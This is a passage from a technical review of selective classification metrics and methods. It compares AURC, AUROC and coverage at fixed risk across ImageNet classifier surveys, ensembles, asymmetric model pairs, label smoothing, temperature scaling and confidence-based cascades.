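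Zhao had also reported that this signal beat simpler ones on AURC, without stating the range of coverage. Cochran computed the area both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage, the share of problems that Zhao's signal had accepted. Three of the eight combinations of model and dataset show the effect (lower is better):

| Model and dataset | Range | No-rise signal | Number of rises | Final entropy |
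|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | full | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| | to 73.7% | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | full | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| | to 73.7% | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | full | 0.417 | 0.358 | 0.330 |
| | to 73.7% | 0.392 | 0.322 | 0.296 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the final entropy outperforms the no-rise signal over the full curve but does worse over the shorter range. Across all eight combinations, it does better in seven over the full curve and six over the shorter range, so Zhao's claim fails over both. Some of the reversals are too small to mean much, such as the 0.001 difference between the first two signals for Qwen on GSM8K. Zhao's published figures fit neither range well. The AURC given for a perfect ranking is 0.068, whereas 63% accuracy implies about 0.08 for the full curve and 0.01 for the shorter range.

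Ties also changed one of Cochran's registered results. A learned filter was expected to have a lower selective risk than the no-rise signal at the same coverage. The filter's scores took few distinct values, so its threshold admitted whole blocks of tied answers, and on GSM8K with Qwen it accepted 87% of cases instead of 59%. All eight intervals included zero. Cochran then accepted exactly the number of answers needed to match coverage, broke ties at random and averaged over 100 draws. With this change, the filter reduced risk on both Qwen datasets, by 1.4 points on GSM8K (interval 0.3 to 2.8) and 15.5 points on MATH-500 (2.7 to 31.3). Cochran chose the tie rule after seeing the problem, which weakens the result, though the rule never uses the correct answers.

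In the same analysis, the filter appeared to cut risk by 54.7 points on MATH-500 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with an interval from 0 to 100. The comparison accepted answers to only three of 200 held-out problems (1.5% coverage). Larger test sets would not remove all the uncertainty in such studies, because language models give different answers when run again. Two runs of Qwen on the same MATH-500 problems, with different length limits, agreed on only 48% of final answers.

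Cross-validation divides the data into folds and tests on each in turn, so the evaluator can either average the areas under the folds' curves or pool all predictions into one curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* reports both results for 917 cell images in five folds. It compares a single network, Swin-Tiny, with an ensemble that averages the outputs of Swin-Tiny and a second network.

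| | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at full coverage | 31 | 25 |
| AURC, average of five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Coverage before the first error, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |

The ensemble's AURC is about half the single network's by the first method and less than a third by the second. Because the folds' scores are on different scales, pooling can rank a confident error from one fold ahead of correct predictions from another. The fold average is the safer figure, and the paper bases its statistical tests on it. The paper also integrates from $1/n$ to 1 and divides the result by the width, which has little effect by comparison, raising the area in a fold of 183 images by about 0.5%.

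The most striking contrast, 18.3% against 72.8%, is also the most fragile, because each figure depends on the position of a single image, the most confident error in the pooled list. Changing one image's label could change Swin-Tiny's figure substantially.

The ensemble had the lower AURC in all five folds, and a paired t-test gave $p = 0.028$. The paper advises caution because any two networks trained on different folds share nearly two-thirds of their training images. With five folds, a test that uses only the direction of each difference could not have gone below $p = 0.06$, however large the ensemble's advantage. The evidence favours the ensemble for ranking, but the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for Swin-Tiny, and AURC does not distinguish those errors from false alarms.

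## Surveys of existing models: 523 ImageNet classifiers

Crossing curves matter only if models that people use produce them. Galil and colleagues looked for them in 523 trained classifiers, all publicly available from the software libraries Torchvision and Timm. Each classifier sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

The full survey came out in 2023 and covers only models available by then. It includes 17 versions of CLIP, an early vision-language model that learned to match images with captions. An earlier version of the survey, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), covered 484 classifiers.

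Galil and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score in nearly every comparison. They report correctness AUROC, AURC, calibration error and coverage at a fixed accuracy. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. To judge a training method, they compared pairs of models with the same architecture whose training differed only in that method.

### A crossing between two real models

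The survey's main example compares EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. Cattelan and Silva later tested both models on 45,000 images, along with ViT-L/16-384, which had the highest AUROC in the survey. The AURC below for ViT-B/32-SAM is calculated from the accuracy and normalised AURC they report.

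| | EfficientNet-V2-XL | ViT-B/32-SAM | ViT-L/16-384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 85.6% | 73.7% | 87.1% |
| AURC | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.026 |
| Coverage at 2% risk | none | 36.2% | 61.9% |

In the pair mentioned earlier, EfficientNet-V2-XL has the better AURC but never reaches 95% selective accuracy, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet's 11.9-point accuracy lead guarantees it lower risk above about 88% coverage, so their risk-coverage curves must cross somewhere between 50% and 88%.

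Chance in the test set cannot explain this. At 36.2% coverage, each model accepts about 16,300 images. ViT-B/32-SAM misclassifies about 330 of its accepted images, and EfficientNet misclassifies at least 810. At very low coverage, EfficientNet's risk rises as the threshold tightens, because many of its errors are among its most confident predictions.

Which model is better depends on the risk limit. At a limit of 15%, EfficientNet can classify every image, while ViT-B/32-SAM could classify at most 87% of them, even with a perfect ranking.

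### Coverage at 99% accuracy

In an appendix, Galil and colleagues rank all 523 models by their coverage at 99% selective accuracy. They had in mind tasks such as labelling a huge collection of images, where a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. Only vision transformers (ViTs) covered more than 30% of the images. The top-ranked ViT covered 47%, and it also reached 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. ViTs also had higher coverage than other models of similar size or overall accuracy.

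On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 47% coverage at 1% risk means about 235 errors among 23,500 accepted predictions. The 95% interval for the risk is roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. Choosing the best of 523 models and reading its threshold off the test curve makes the result slightly optimistic, but this bias is far too small to explain a 17-point lead over every other kind of model.

### The investment example

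The survey uses the two hypothetical stock forecasters described earlier to show how much the choice of metric matters. One is 95% accurate with constant confidence, and the other is 40% accurate but gives every correct prediction higher confidence than any incorrect one.

| Metric | Constant confidence | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.54 |
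| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at 1% risk (higher is better) | 0% | 40% |

The paper prints 0.12 for the second forecaster's AURC, which is too low. With an error rate of 0.6, the earlier formula for the AURC of a perfect ranking gives

$$0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.23.$$

The same formula closely matches the paper's values for two other perfect rankings. The correction does not change the order of the forecasters.

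Galil and colleagues consider the second forecaster better and fault the first four metrics for missing this. But the two risk-coverage curves cross at 42% coverage, so neither forecaster is better for everyone. Suppose a wrong forecast incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $\rho$. The first forecaster loses 0.05 per stock if it always answers, while the second loses $0.6\rho$ by abstaining on 60% of stocks. The second is therefore better only if $\rho < 1/12$. An investor who loses more than that by missing an opportunity should prefer the first.

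### The case for AUROC and coverage at risk

Galil and colleagues recommend coverage at a fixed risk when an application sets a risk limit, because it measures what the operator needs. When requirements are unknown or likely to change, as is often the case, they favour AUROC. Their survey compares models with very different accuracies to find which ones rank their own predictions well, and neither AURC nor E-AURC isolates that ability. They add that no metric suits every task. For example, a weather forecaster who must always give a probability needs calibration, and AUROC is irrelevant there.

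In an earlier paper, Ding and colleagues had objected that AUROC can rise when a classifier's least confident correct predictions become wrong and its confidence scores stay the same. In the example with ten predictions, System B is wrong at ranks 7, 8 and 10 and has an AUROC of 0.90. If its prediction at rank 9 becomes wrong too, AUROC rises to 1, although risk increases at 90% and 100% coverage and stays the same at lower coverage.

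Galil and colleagues reply that a real model's scores would change along with its predictions. They also argue that the higher AUROC reflects a real improvement, since a user of the altered model can set a threshold that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The second argument fails because the original system B already gives its user the same six correct answers at 60% coverage.

Their evidence from real models is more persuasive. The model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy of the 523, and the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, so AUROC did not systematically favour inaccurate models. However, Cattelan and Silva point out that tuning a confidence score to raise AUROC may not produce the best risk-coverage curve.

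Coverage at risk separates models poorly under a strict risk limit. Many models score zero or close to it, so one that narrowly misses the limit scores about the same as one that misses it badly.

### Distillation, dropout and architecture

Among the training methods in the matched pairs, knowledge distillation improved AUROC the most. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Students almost always had a higher AUROC than the same network trained without a teacher, even when the teacher's AUROC was poor. In one set of models, the student was a pruned copy of its teacher (a copy with parts removed) and outperformed it. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement, which suggests that distillation was responsible.

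Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, slightly improved calibration but tended to lower AUROC.

The survey also tested the dropout entropy described earlier, a form of Monte Carlo dropout, with 30 runs per image. AUROC fell in all 11 networks, including from 0.866 to 0.850 for one version of VGG16. But this comparison both adds dropout and changes the score from maximum probability to entropy. In Cattelan and Silva's results for the same network, changing the score alone lowers AUROC to 0.856, so it may account for more than half of the loss.

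Some ViTs ranked better than all other models, but ViTs trained with different recipes did not stand out. More pretraining data does not explain the difference. Plex L, a large modified ViT designed partly for good uncertainty estimates and pretrained on 4 billion images, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen ViTs trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k did better, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters.

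Galil and colleagues compared seven ViT training recipes, three of which produced the excellent models. They concluded that batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update, was the only remaining possible cause. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others. Their table shows two other possible causes. All three successful recipes used dropout during training, and none of the other four did. The other four all used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, and none of the successful ones did. Galil and colleagues ruled out advanced augmentations such as CutMix because two of the successful recipes did well without them. This shows that these techniques did not make the good models good, but they could still have made the other models worse.

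### Why the correlations change sign

Across the whole collection, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, but within single families the relationship was often strong. These rank correlations run from −1 to 1:

| Family | Models | AUROC and accuracy | AUROC and number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| XCiT (another transformer) | 28 | −0.68 | −0.79 |
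| XCiT with distillation | 28 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.63 |

The near-zero correlation across all 523 models thus hides opposite trends. The survey suggests that uncertainty estimates improve with extra resources in some architectures but not in others. Architecture alone cannot explain the difference, because distillation reverses the sign of the correlation for XCiT without changing the architecture.

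Part of the reason is that larger models usually make fewer errors, and the effect on AUROC depends on which errors disappear. If system B corrects its error at rank 10, AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.75 because the easiest error to detect is gone. If it corrects the error at rank 7 instead, AUROC rises to 0.94. Both corrections improve accuracy equally, and neither makes the risk-coverage curve worse at any coverage. A negative correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that larger models are worse selective classifiers.

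Some of the variation is also noise. Several families in the survey have only four models, so a correlation of 1 or −1 arises by chance one time in twelve.

### Repairing the score

Cattelan and Silva asked whether the poor rankings came from the networks or from the confidence score. They took 84 ImageNet classifiers, including the survey's most striking cases, and replaced the maximum softmax probability without retraining anything. Their best method starts from the logits. It subtracts their mean, which gives a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ classes, and uses as the confidence score

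$$\frac{\max_j z_j}{\left(\sum_j |z_j|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

A small set of labelled images determines the value of $p$. Fewer than 500 were enough for nearly the best result on ImageNet.

The new score raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87 and cut its AURC from 0.070 to 0.034. The model could then classify 55.3% of images at 2% risk, compared with 36.2% for ViT-B/32-SAM, which gained almost nothing from any of the new scores. At this risk limit, the two models rank in the opposite order from the survey. Overall, 58 of the 84 classifiers improved noticeably. With the best score for each model, ranking by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy.

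Anyone who used these models with the usual score would encounter the crossing found in the survey, but the crossing does not show that EfficientNet-V2-XL lacked the information needed to identify its errors.

### Testing one possible cause

A survey of downloaded models can show that crossings occur but not why, because the models differ in architecture, data, optimiser, augmentation and labels all at once. Matched pairs help only where someone has already trained both versions.

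In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested one suspected cause, label smoothing, by training their own networks and varying only that. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the correct class's target probability of 1 and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. Many ImageNet training recipes use it because it tends to improve accuracy.

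On ImageNet, networks trained with label smoothing had slightly lower risk at high coverage but higher risk at low coverage than the same networks trained without it, so changing one training setting made the risk-coverage curves cross. At a 1% risk limit, all the smoothed networks had close to zero coverage.

Xia and colleagues trace the effect to the training gradients. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing pushes down the logit of the predicted class with a strength of

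$$\alpha(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. The push is strongest when the prediction is likely to be right, so correct predictions lose confidence relative to wrong ones. Cattelan and Silva's normalised score largely reverses this. It greatly improved the smoothed networks and made little difference to the others.

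Xia and colleagues found that many of the weak performers in the survey had been trained with label smoothing, which probably contributed to their poor results. It cannot be the only cause, because Galil and colleagues' table shows that all three successful ViT recipes used label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$, while one of the unsuccessful recipes used none.

### Larger and newer collections

In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) extended the survey to 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, including newer models such as EVA and more versions of CLIP. They also changed the task so that a model unsure of the exact class can give a broader one, such as "dog" instead of "golden retriever". Coverage then measures how specific the answers are. An exact class counts as 1, the broadest category as 0, and a category containing 10 of the 1,000 classes as two-thirds.

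The area under the resulting curve was about 15% smaller on average than with plain abstention. In matched pairs, distillation reduced the area by a median of about 10%. CLIP models with an added classification layer trained on ImageNet improved most, with some reductions above 40%. Without that layer, the same CLIP models classify images by comparing them with written class names, and they did much worse and had lower AUROC.

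Pretraining on larger image collections also helped in this survey, whereas Galil and colleagues had found that it tended to lower AUROC. The two results are compatible because the area used in this survey depends strongly on accuracy. Goren and colleagues count the broadest category as always correct, so with plain abstention their risk is the generalized risk and their area is the AUGRC. For a model with an AUROC of 0.85, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% lowers AUGRC by 31% with no change in AUROC. Goren and colleagues' analysis suggests that accuracy does not explain all of the gains.

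Some more recent work on vision-language models tests new methods on a few models. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) evaluates confidence scores for CLIP and EVA by AURC and its normalised form. *SIEVES* (2026) uses five benchmarks unlike the models' training data to test systems that answer questions about images. It reports AURC and coverage at seven risk limits from 1% to 30%, so readers can see whether the best method changes with the limit. But its main table shows only the strictest limit at which at least one method answers 10% or more of the questions. Because that limit depends on the results, a user with a fixed risk limit needs the results for all seven limits, which are in the appendix.

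## Controlled experiments: ensembles against single models

Deep ensembles allow a cleaner test than a survey of downloaded models, because a researcher can train the same network several times on the same data, average the outputs and compare the average with a single member. The ensemble usually has the lower risk-coverage curve. It can lower the curve by correcting some of the member's errors, reordering the confidence scores, or both, and these two changes help at different operating points.

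### Separating corrections from reordering

A hybrid classifier separates the ensemble's effect on confidence ranking from its effect on predictions. It uses the single network's predictions and the ensemble's confidence scores. The hybrid and the single network therefore have the same accuracy at full coverage, and any gap between their risk-coverage curves comes from the ranking. The remaining gap between the hybrid and the full ensemble comes from the ensemble's different predictions.

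The hybrid's score should be the probability that the ensemble gives to the single network's label. The ensemble's highest probability would be misleading, because it may belong to a different label.

System A from the earlier example is wrong at ranks 3 and 9 of ten predictions. Suppose A belongs to an ensemble that corrects the error at rank 3, but with such low confidence that this input drops to rank 10. The other inputs keep their order, so A's second error moves up to rank 8.

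| Predictions from | Ranking from | Errors at ranks | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 9 | 20% | 20% | 0.164 |
| A | ensemble | 8, 10 | 0% | 20% | 0.044 |
| ensemble | A | 9 | 0% | 10% | 0.021 |
| ensemble | ensemble | 8 | 0% | 10% | 0.034 |

The ensemble lowers AURC by 0.130. If the hybrid in the second row is the intermediate step, reordering accounts for 0.120 of this and corrections for 0.010. If the third row is the intermediate step, corrections lower AURC by 0.143 and the new ranking raises it slightly. Both calculations are valid, because the ensemble corrected the error at rank 3 and also assigned that input lower confidence, and either change alone would have removed the error from the top of the list. A hybrid experiment therefore measures how much a better confidence score can lower AURC without new predictions, but it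 does not divide the improvement uniquely between reordering and corrections.

Corrections matter little at strict thresholds. Suppose one of $M$ members gives its own label a probability of $p$. That label then receives at least $p/M$ in the average, so the ensemble's confidence in any other label is at most

$$1 - \frac{p}{M}.$$

With five members and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 0.82. A system with a threshold of 0.95 would abstain on such an input whether or not the ensemble had corrected the prediction. Unless the member's confidence was very low, a corrected prediction is accepted only at higher coverage.

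Researchers who confuse the two effects can credit the wrong part of a method. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) re-examined leading methods that add an output or network component for deciding when to abstain. They concluded that these methods did well because their training produced a better classifier, and that the classifier's own scores were a better basis for selection than the added component.

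### Where the members disagree

Ding, Cao and Luo (2023), in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*, asked why averaging improves the ranking. It helps partly because a single member with low confidence is enough to keep an input out of the top of the list. For five members to average 0.99 confidence in a label, each must give it at least 0.95, because the other four can contribute at most 1 each.

Their theory divides inputs into definite ones, on which all members give identical probabilities, and ambiguous ones, on which the probabilities vary. If the joint density of the members' probabilities on ambiguous inputs is bounded, the chance that the ensemble's confidence in an ambiguous input reaches $t$ is at most

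$$M^{M-1} B\,(1-t)^M,$$

where $B$ depends on that bound. With five members, halving the distance between $t$ and 1 divides this limit by 32. For a single network that is sometimes almost certain about ambiguous inputs, the corresponding chance only halves. Close to 1, the inputs that the ensemble accepts are therefore nearly all definite.

The proof also assumes that, at the highest confidence, a member makes more errors on ambiguous inputs than on definite ones, and that it is sometimes almost certain about both kinds. The ensemble then has a lower selective risk than the member at every coverage below some positive limit. The theorem does not give a value for this limit, but Ding, Cao and Luo estimated that it exceeded 50% on several datasets. Averaging does not prevent confident errors that all the members share, and the theory counts the inputs that cause them as definite.

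The researchers tested the idea with ensembles of five networks on three image datasets and three text datasets. They ranked the test inputs by how much the members' probabilities differed, then built a classifier that used the ensemble on the half with the most disagreement and a single member on the rest. Its risk-coverage curve almost coincided with the full ensemble's. When they instead used the ensemble only on the half with the least disagreement, the curve almost coincided with the single member's. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, with a 100-class subset of ImageNet and with ensembles of 20 members.

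This result holds partly by construction, since averaging nearly identical outputs cannot change much. Half of the inputs account for almost the whole gain, which is the informative part of the result. An operator cannot use this to save computation, because identifying those inputs requires running every ensemble member.

On the full curves, the ensemble had lower risk than the single member at every coverage for five of the six datasets. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the single member was better near 30% and 90% coverage. The paper attributes this to the small test set of about 400 pairs. At 30% coverage, the system accepts only about 120 of them, so one error changes the risk by 0.8 percentage points.

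### Four methods on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four methods on CIFAR-100, each with three architectures: a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50. The results are averages over five random seeds. The methods were:

- the maximum softmax probability of one network
- the same score after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which trains normally for half of the time, then gradually adjusts uncertain training labels towards the network's own predictions and adds an output for abstaining
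- a deep ensemble of five networks

They reported E-AURC and calibration error, both of which are better when lower. These are the values for the single network and the ensemble, as the website PaperNotes reproduces them from Rabanser and Papernot:

| Architecture | E-AURC, single | E-AURC, ensemble | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.086 | 0.065 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
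| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.030 |

An E-AURC of 0.086 means selective accuracy is 8.6 percentage points below the oracle ceiling, averaged over all coverages. Ensembling reduces this shortfall by 24% for the small network, 21% for ResNet-18 and 16% for WideResNet-50. Replacing the small network with a single ResNet-18 reduces it by 62%, so on this measure architecture matters much more than ensembling.

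Temperature scaling cut the small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but its E-AURC only from 0.086 to 0.085. Self-adaptive training gave a calibration error of 0.116 and an E-AURC of 0.081. The ensemble was worse calibrated than the temperature-scaled network but a much better selective classifier.

The paper attributes the ensemble's lead to the way its score reorders predictions, but E-AURC cannot establish this because it also depends on accuracy. If an ensemble raised accuracy from 77% to 80% and its E-AURC stayed at the same fraction of the value for a random ranking, E-AURC would fall by 11%, about half of the improvement for ResNet-18. Ranking one member's predictions by the ensemble's score would have shown how much the score could achieve alone.

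In a second test of the ranking, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small auxiliary network to predict a ResNet-18 classifier's errors from its internal features. If the auxiliary network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score leaves out usable information. On CIFAR-100, this advantage grew considerably during training for the single network, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, the advantage was small only for the ensemble.

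The comparison may favor the ensemble, though. The auxiliary network received the average of the members' internal features. Because independently trained networks do not store the same information in the same positions, averaging may have destroyed information that the auxiliary network needed.

An area also doesn't show at which coverages an operator would benefit. The small network's ensemble comes 2.1 percentage points closer to the ceiling on average, but the gain at 95% coverage could be much smaller or larger. At full coverage, every method's distance from the ceiling is zero, because the ceiling there is the classifier's own accuracy. Small differences at a given coverage may also be unreliable, since most of those in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark were not statistically significant.

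### When the members get worse

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports the same kind of area for four other image comparisons, with and without differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and lower values give stronger privacy.

| Dataset | Single, no privacy | Ensemble, no privacy | Single, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Ensemble, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
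|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.222 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.127 |

Without privacy, the ensemble reduces E-AURC by 63% on CIFAR-10. At low error rates, the E-AURC of a random ranking is almost proportional to the error rate, so higher accuracy alone could explain this reduction only if the ensemble removed about 63% of the errors. Ensembles of this kind rarely remove that many, which suggests that the ranking also improved substantially.

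With strong privacy, the ensemble is a worse selective classifier than a single network on three of the four datasets. Its members all learn from the same records and must share one privacy limit, so each trains with more noise than a single network would. Training the members on separate parts of the data avoids sharing the limit but gives each member less to learn from, and it produced even worse selective classifiers.

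An alternative method compares the predictions that one network makes at different stages of its training. It needs only one training run, so it uses no additional privacy budget. Under strong privacy it did better, with an area of 0.152 on CIFAR-10. Averaging several networks thus helps only if adding networks doesn't make each one much worse.

### The dispute over temperature scaling

Galil and colleagues reported that temperature scaling "consistently and greatly" improves AUROC and selective performance, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found almost no effect on E-AURC. They disagree less than it seems, because the results in Galil and colleagues' survey vary with the temperature. AUROC tended to rise in networks for which calibration chose a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, and to fall in those with a temperature above 1.

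The CIFAR-100 networks probably belong to the second group. Networks trained for 200 epochs on a small dataset with ordinary labels usually become overconfident, and calibration corrects this with a temperature above 1. Many ImageNet recipes instead use label smoothing, which lowers confidence and, as Xia and colleagues showed, damages the ranking. These networks could gain more from a temperature below 1. The two papers' findings may therefore both be correct for the networks tested.

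Their general conclusions still conflict. In a thesis from August 2025, Rabanser says that simple recalibration cannot repair a poor ranking. The October paper allows modest improvements from temperature scaling but calls its effect inherently limited. For some networks, though, the effect is as large as an ensemble's. In Cattelan and Silva's experiment, ordinary temperature scaling reduced EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised E-AURC by 20%. The survey's claim of a consistent benefit is also too strong, because some networks lost AUROC.

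Temperature scaling needs only a small labelled set and adds almost no computation, so a fair test of whether an ensemble ranks predictions better should compare the ensemble with a temperature-scaled single network.

### A large model with a small partner

An ensemble of two equal-sized models takes twice the computation of one. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) tests a combination that needs less computation, pairing a large image classifier with a much smaller one. In one pair, the large model has 89 million parameters and is 84.1% accurate on ImageNet, and the small one has 9 million and is 79.7% accurate. Running both takes about 11% more computation than running the large model alone.

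The method adds the two models' logits with separate weights:

$$f_{\text{duo}}(x) = w_{\text{large}}\, f_{\text{large}}(x) + w_{\text{small}}\, f_{\text{small}}(x).$$

The two weights are chosen to maximize the likelihood of the correct labels on a validation set. If the small model is useless, its weight can fall to zero. On Caltech 256, a dataset of everyday objects, the large model's weight was up to seven times the small one's when the models differed greatly in size. Equal weights often made such a pair less accurate than the large model alone.

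Zhou and colleagues combined four large models with many small ones and used five test sets: ImageNet, Caltech 256, iWildCam's wildlife photographs, a newly collected version of ImageNet, and iWildCam photographs from unfamiliar camera locations. They had already temperature-scaled the single models they fine-tuned, so recalibration alone does not explain the improvement on those datasets.

Accuracy improved consistently only once the small model added about 10% to the computation. With smaller models, it sometimes fell slightly. AURC and coverage at 98% accuracy improved even with the smallest models. The paper reports gains of up to 10–15% when the small model adds 10–20% to the computation. Its summary figure measures these gains relative to the distance from a perfect score.

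The hybrid described above, a score-only version of the method, explains the difference. It keeps the large model's predictions and uses the pair's probability for the predicted label as the confidence score. Its AUROC was significantly higher than the large model's, and its coverage at 98% accuracy almost always matched the full method's. At this strict limit, the small model helps mainly by identifying which of the large model's answers to trust.

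A less accurate model can do this if its errors are sufficiently different. Suppose the large model has the same confidence in 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are right. The small model agrees with 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model agrees | 720 | 30 | 4% |
| Small model disagrees | 180 | 70 | 28% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 10% |

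With a risk limit of 5%, the large model alone could not accept this group. Using agreement between the two models as the score lets the system accept 750 of the predictions without changing any of them. When the models disagree, the large model is right in 72% of cases, so switching to the small model's predictions would lower accuracy. The small model can therefore improve the ranking even though it is too weak to improve accuracy.

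The experiments cover only image classification. They report coverage at one strict target, 98% accuracy, and the area under the whole risk-coverage curve (AURC), so an operator with a risk limit of 5% or 10% would have to measure the gain at that limit. The method also worked with a "model soup", a single network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies. Adding a small second network to a soup of five copies improved accuracy, AURC and coverage at 98% accuracy.

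### Fine-tuned copies and language models

Many current systems fine-tune a large pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues point out that ensembles of such models gain less than ensembles trained from scratch. The fine-tuned copies start from the same weights and tend to converge to similar solutions, so they make similar errors. This matters because nearly all of the ensemble's gain in Ding, Cao and Luo's experiment came from inputs on which the members disagreed.

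A standard formula shows how quickly similarity reduces the benefit. If each member's output has variance $\sigma^2$ around its mean and any two members have correlation $r$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Five uncorrelated members reduce the variance by 80%. With a correlation of 0.8, they reduce it by only 16%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 20%. A small model with a different architecture and its own pretraining can therefore add more information than another copy of the large model, even though it is less accurate.

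Fine-tuned language models can still benefit from averaging. In a preliminary experiment, Rabanser and Papernot used Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, to answer multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects). They fine-tuned five copies with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The ensemble had a lower E-AURC and better calibration than the single model, while temperature scaling improved only calibration. The comparison does not include a single fine-tuned copy, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning.

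The same experiments illustrate why accuracy needs to accompany E-AURC. The larger Gemma 3 12B had a lower E-AURC than the 4B model on both benchmarks. Dividing each E-AURC by its value for a random ranking at the same accuracy removes that advantage:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | E-AURC | Normalised E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
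| MMLU, 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger model answers more questions correctly but, by this measure, ranks its answers no better. Without knowing the ensemble's accuracy, we can't tell whether its lower E-AURC also comes from higher accuracy rather than better ranking.

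## Controlled experiments: cascades under a computing budget

The asymmetric pairs in the previous section reduce the computation an ensemble needs by making the second network small. A cascade can keep both networks at full size and run the second only on selected inputs, so its value depends on how it selects them.

### Why low confidence is the wrong test

An ordinary cascade runs the second model on every input for which the first model's confidence falls below an exit threshold. This suits a classifier that has to answer every input, because the least confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong, and each one the second model corrects raises accuracy.

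An ordinary cascade runs its second model on the inputs where the first model is least confident, but a selective classifier rejects most of those anyway. Suppose the classifier ranks 1,000 inputs by the first model's confidence and accepts the top 550. With a budget of 200 second-model runs, the cascade uses them all on ranks 801 to 1,000, where the second model changes the result only if it raises an input by more than 250 places. To reach the inputs on both sides of the cut-off, say ranks 451 to 650, the cascade has to run the second model on all 550 inputs from rank 451 to rank 1,000.

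One member with low confidence can cause an input to be rejected because it limits the average. If a two-member system accepts inputs when the average is at least 0.8, it will reject every input for which the first member's highest probability is below 0.6, whatever the second member outputs.

Xia and Bouganis saw the effect of this waste in a cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks on ImageNet. Accuracy over all images rose quickly as the cascade passed on more images. Coverage at 5% risk (Cov@5) improved only after a much larger increase in computation, and it jumped when the exit threshold crossed the acceptance threshold.

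### The window rule

Their alternative runs the second model only on inputs close to the acceptance threshold, where a modest change in the score can reverse the decision:

1. Choose an operating point, such as 5% risk or 80% coverage. On labelled validation data, find the threshold on the first model's confidence that gives this operating point.
2. Mark the scores that lie 10 percentiles above and 10 percentiles below that threshold. These are the edges of the window.
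3. In use, run the first model on every input. If the score is outside the window, keep the first model's prediction and score.
4. If the score is inside the window, run the second model, average the two outputs, and take the prediction and score from the average.
5. Accept or reject each input by its final score, using a new threshold set on the final scores of the validation data.

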